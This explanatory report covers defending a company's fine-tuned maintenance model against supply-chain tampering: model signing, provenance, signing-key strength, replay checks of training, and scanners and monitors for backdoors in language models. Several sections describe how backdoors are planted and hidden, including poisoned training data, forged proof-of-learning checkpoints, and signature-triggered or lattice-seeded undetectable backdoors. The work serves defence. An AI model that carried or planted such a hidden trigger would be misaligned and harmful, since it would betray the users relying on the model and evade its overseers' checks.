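A model usually consists of many files, and someone could replace just one of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common format for signing all the files together, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program lists each file's path and digest in a manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), then signs the manifest. According to OpenSSF, this works for models of any format and size.

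A model signature shows who released the files, but not how they were made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a statement from the build system about what it built and from which sources. At build level 1 the statement exists, at level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs. A shared platform needs level 3, since its users' code runs inside those jobs.

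In-toto is a general format for signed statements about files. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a model signature, SLSA provenance and a bill of materials can all use this format. (A bill of materials lists components such as the public model, the datasets and the libraries.) The release manager's software could then check one set of statements about the pump model instead of three unrelated files.

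In the attack on Ultralytics, provenance would have exposed the versions that the attackers published with a stolen credential, because they didn't come from the project's own build system. But the first altered version did come from that system, so that version's provenance would have been genuine.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for companies that want to adopt signing. According to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the OpenSSF group was extending its format to datasets and agent workflows by July 2026. But signing only helps if the people who download models check the signatures. The pump company can check them when it first downloads the public model and whenever the mechanics' software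 loads a new version from the registry.

### Stolen keys and weak keys

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. An intruder with a stolen key can sign an altered model, and it will pass every signature check. OpenAI's agents found a signing key at Hugging Face in July, although that key was for signing identity tokens rather than models.

One way to prevent the theft of a signing key is not to keep one. *One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes an internet standard under which a program creates a key, signs once and immediately destroys the key. Sigstore, a signing service that the OpenSSF format supports, works in a similar way. The signer logs in and gets a certificate that is valid for minutes, and the signature goes into a public log. To forge a signature, an attacker then needs the release manager's login, and the release manager can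 find the forged signature in the log.

An attacker could also work out the private key from the public one. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is in the public key. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to find the two primes for an 896-bit challenge number on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes this as the second record in 16 days.

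The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which means an average of about 1,100 GPUs at once. The work needed to factor a number *N* with the standard method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, and breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much. The 1,024-bit key would need about 900 GPU-years, which a large company could afford. Better methods could reduce the work for both keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one such improvement, though keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

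In September researchers forged RSA signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it, using 1,380 core-years of processor time (TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026)). Their attack needs a signer who signs things without seeing them. Some privacy systems require this, but it is unsuitable for signing models.

Recent work has also raised doubts about some alternatives to RSA. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a new theoretical attack on elliptic-curve keys. Claude Mythos Preview helped find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, though Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that this affects no system in use. Some companies already sign software with ML-DSA, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers. Ryan's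 *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises them to change nothing for now.

A 3,072-bit RSA key would be ample for the pump company today. The company should also be able to switch signing methods quickly and re-sign its models, because a water utility may use the same model for years.

### Checking the training by running it again

A signed record can still be false, because an intruder who controls the training job could train on other data and record that the job used the approved data. Someone else can check the record by loading one checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

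*OVIG* (2026) describes a system in which the company training a model commits to the model's state at regular intervals, including the temporary values the training program needs to continue. A committee then reruns the training from one committed state and compares the result with the next. The rerun has to use the same data order, random seed and settings as the original.

The idea goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, who wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model instead of stealing it. Their verifier reran the training steps in which the weights changed most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) forged such proofs with much less computation than training takes. They invented checkpoints, then slightly altered the recorded training examples until a step from one checkpoint landed close enough to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023)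 showed that a forger could include a few genuine large steps for the verifier to rerun and invent the rest.

A team can defend against both attacks by choosing the segments at random after the records are final, and by checking the examples against the approved dataset. Deciding how closely results must match remains a problem, because honest runs on different GPUs differ slightly and verifiers need to allow for this.

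The differences come from rounding. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Then

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models may add them in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded. Training programs usually add with enough precision to keep each difference tiny, but differences can grow over thousands of steps. An edit to a whole layer would probably still be noticeable, but an attacker who spread a change over many segments might stay within the tolerance for each one.

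A team can repeat a training run exactly under controlled conditions. In *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026), researchers repeated two complete training runs of 2,048 steps each, one of them on a different GPU, and every bit of the final weights matched. However, both GPUs were the same model, and each run fitted on a single GPU. The study's checks added about 12% to its training steps in total.

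For a company that can keep its hardware and software fixed, rerunning a random sample is probably the best method available today. Its cost depends on how small a change the company wants to catch. Suppose the pump project divides its run into 100 equal segments:

| Segments rerun | Extra computing | Chance of catching one altered segment | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
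| 10 | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| 30 | 30% | 30% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A complete training state also needs storage, commonly 14 bytes per parameter, so saving 100 of them for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 98 terabytes.

A cryptographic proof would let the company check every training step without repeating any, but producing one is far too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and the pump model has 7,000 times as many.

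A replay uses the recorded data and code, so if those contain the false repair guides or an altered loss calculation, even a perfect replay will reproduce the backdoor.

### Looking for a backdoor

To find poison that was there from the start, the company has to examine the data or the model. Data filters flag unusual examples, such as near-identical texts with conflicting labels. They work best against crude poisoning and missed nearly all of the poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*.

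A team can also search the finished model for a backdoor trigger. Models memorise some of their training text, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has the model write freely and looks for a trigger in the output. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

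The scanner worked less well when the hidden behaviour varied. It found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. A vague trigger may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was text that sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's free writing was related to the backdoor.

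A customer who can see only a model's answers can test it for a backdoor by feeding each answer back in as the next prompt, to see whether the model eventually produces the trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), 2.16% of attempts on backdoored models found a trigger, and 0.17% of attempts on clean models raised a false alarm. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts per model would find a trigger in 89% of backdoored models but also raise a false alarm in about 16% of clean ones.

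Other methods inspect the weights or the model's internal calculations. The weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* detected every backdoored model tested, but it needs clean models with similar training to compare against. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small steps. After the researchers rescaled the changes in each model's weights to a common size, it flagged none of the six.

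| Method | What the testers needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Feeding answers back in | The model's answers | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |
| Comparing weights | The model and similar clean models | All backdoored models | 2 of 6 models, then 0 of 6 |

*BackFlush* (2026) uses a different comparison between a suspect model and a clean one. It plants a harmless new backdoor in both and compares how quickly they learn it, because a model that already has a backdoor learns another more quickly.

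Monitoring the model while people use it is less ambitious, since the monitor only has to detect when a backdoor activates. In tests on models with deliberately planted backdoors, simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity scored an input that activated the backdoor higher than one that didn't more than 99% of the time. They worked even when the examples used to train them didn't contain the trigger.

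A monitor can raise many false alarms in daily use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a monitor for models that write by filling in gaps instead of adding one word after another. The monitor wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of inputs to clean models. At those rates, if mechanics ask 20,000 questions a day, they would trigger 1,040 to 1,520 false alarms.

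Researchers planted the backdoors in all these tests, mostly in small or medium-sized models. The pump company should still run the weight comparison on its own model, because it has the original public version and can train a few clean variants of a smaller model to practise on. Finding nothing would give some reassurance that the model has no simple backdoor, but very little that it has none planted by an attacker who knows the tests.

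### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found efficiently. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

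The simplest backdoor can be added to any model. The company adds a step that checks whether small details in an application are a valid digital signature of the rest. If they are, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature. The proof of this assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. If the bank can inspect the model, it might notice the extra step.

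Another construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a type of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The company follows the normal training procedure but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Cryptographers believe that telling them from truly random numbers is hard, because an efficient method would also solve hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

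That assumption survived Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 of a quantum algorithm that, at very large sizes, solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. The algorithm exploits the extra structure that some encryption systems add for speed, whereas the proof relies on lattices without that structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

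The backdoor proof doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems that was refuted in October. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, reports that attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation also remain impractical.

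The skill needed to plant an undetectable backdoor is no longer much of a barrier. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the lattice-based version with ordinary Python tools.

But the result for people who can see the weights covers networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights from a known distribution. The pump model has many layers, and training has changed the weights in all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that multiple layers add a further difficulty, because a hidden signal has to survive passing through them.

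*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to some deep networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. However, the first layer must still be random and fixed, and the later layers must not exaggerate or suppress differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which is a narrower ability than most attackers would want.

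Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the secret key can fool the model at least as effectively as someone who has it, so the backdoor, though still hidden, gives the key holder no advantage.

Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that enter through poisoned labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot hide such a backdoor's trigger rule in the same cryptographic way. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with *m* similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

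In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the proof doesn't provide a way to find them. The proof also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or specially optimised training examples.

The undetectability proof rules out a general test that could certify any model from any supplier. It doesn't show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and the tests above found many of them. The proof also supports the case for controlling the training process, because the lattice-based backdoor works by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a customer could supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer. The pump company could let the university choose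 half of the random seed and record the result before training starts.

### Logs, reviews and a way back

Records protect a team only if an intruder can't rewrite them undetected. An append-only log accepts new entries but makes it obvious if someone changes or deletes an old one. It combines the entries' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest covers the whole log. In a log with a million entries, about 20 digests are enough to prove that a particular record is included.

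The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Sigstore therefore relies on independent monitors and witnesses to check its public log, so Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, doesn't consider a single central log a major problem. The pump company could simply send the log's latest digest to the university every day.

A reviewer can judge whether a change makes sense, which a digest can't show. The pump project's new permissions already require a second person's approval for changed code and new training data. The company should extend that rule to the settings and put the digest of each approved version in the log. It can then set the training job to start only if the code, data and settings match those digests. At ByteDance, a check like this at the start of each job could have exposed the alleged changes to PyTorch on the first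 day.

| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Digests and signatures | Files changed after signing | Earlier poisoning, anything signed with a stolen key |
| Chain of records | Swapped data, code or parent checkpoints | False records from a compromised platform |
| Rerunning segments | Weights that the recorded training didn't produce | Poison in the recorded data or code |
| Data filters and backdoor tests | Some poisoning and simple backdoors, whoever planted them | Subtle data, unfamiliar triggers |
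| Append-only log | Deleted or rewritten records, unexpected signatures | Entries that were false from the start |
| Reviewed changes | Suspicious code, settings or data sources | Plausible mistakes, reviewers who collude |

When one of these checks fails, the company needs to return to a version of the model it can trust, and which version that is depends on the tampering. If someone edited checkpoint 2 before training continued, the company can restart from checkpoint 1. If the repair guides were poisoned, every checkpoint was trained on them, so the company has to remove the guides and start again from the original public model.

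The clean copies should be in storage where neither the training account nor a single administrator can overwrite them. They also have to go back far enough to predate the tampering. By the company's dates, the interference at ByteDance lasted up to two months, so a team that kept only the last four weeks of checkpoints could have had no clean copy left. Storing one 140-gigabyte copy costs about $3 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping one from each month for a year is cheap.

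Before restarting, the company should replace the credentials the intruder might have and rebuild the training machines, or the same altered library could damage the new run. It should also keep the altered checkpoint on an isolated machine, because comparing it with the clean one may be the only way to learn what the intruder wanted the model to do.
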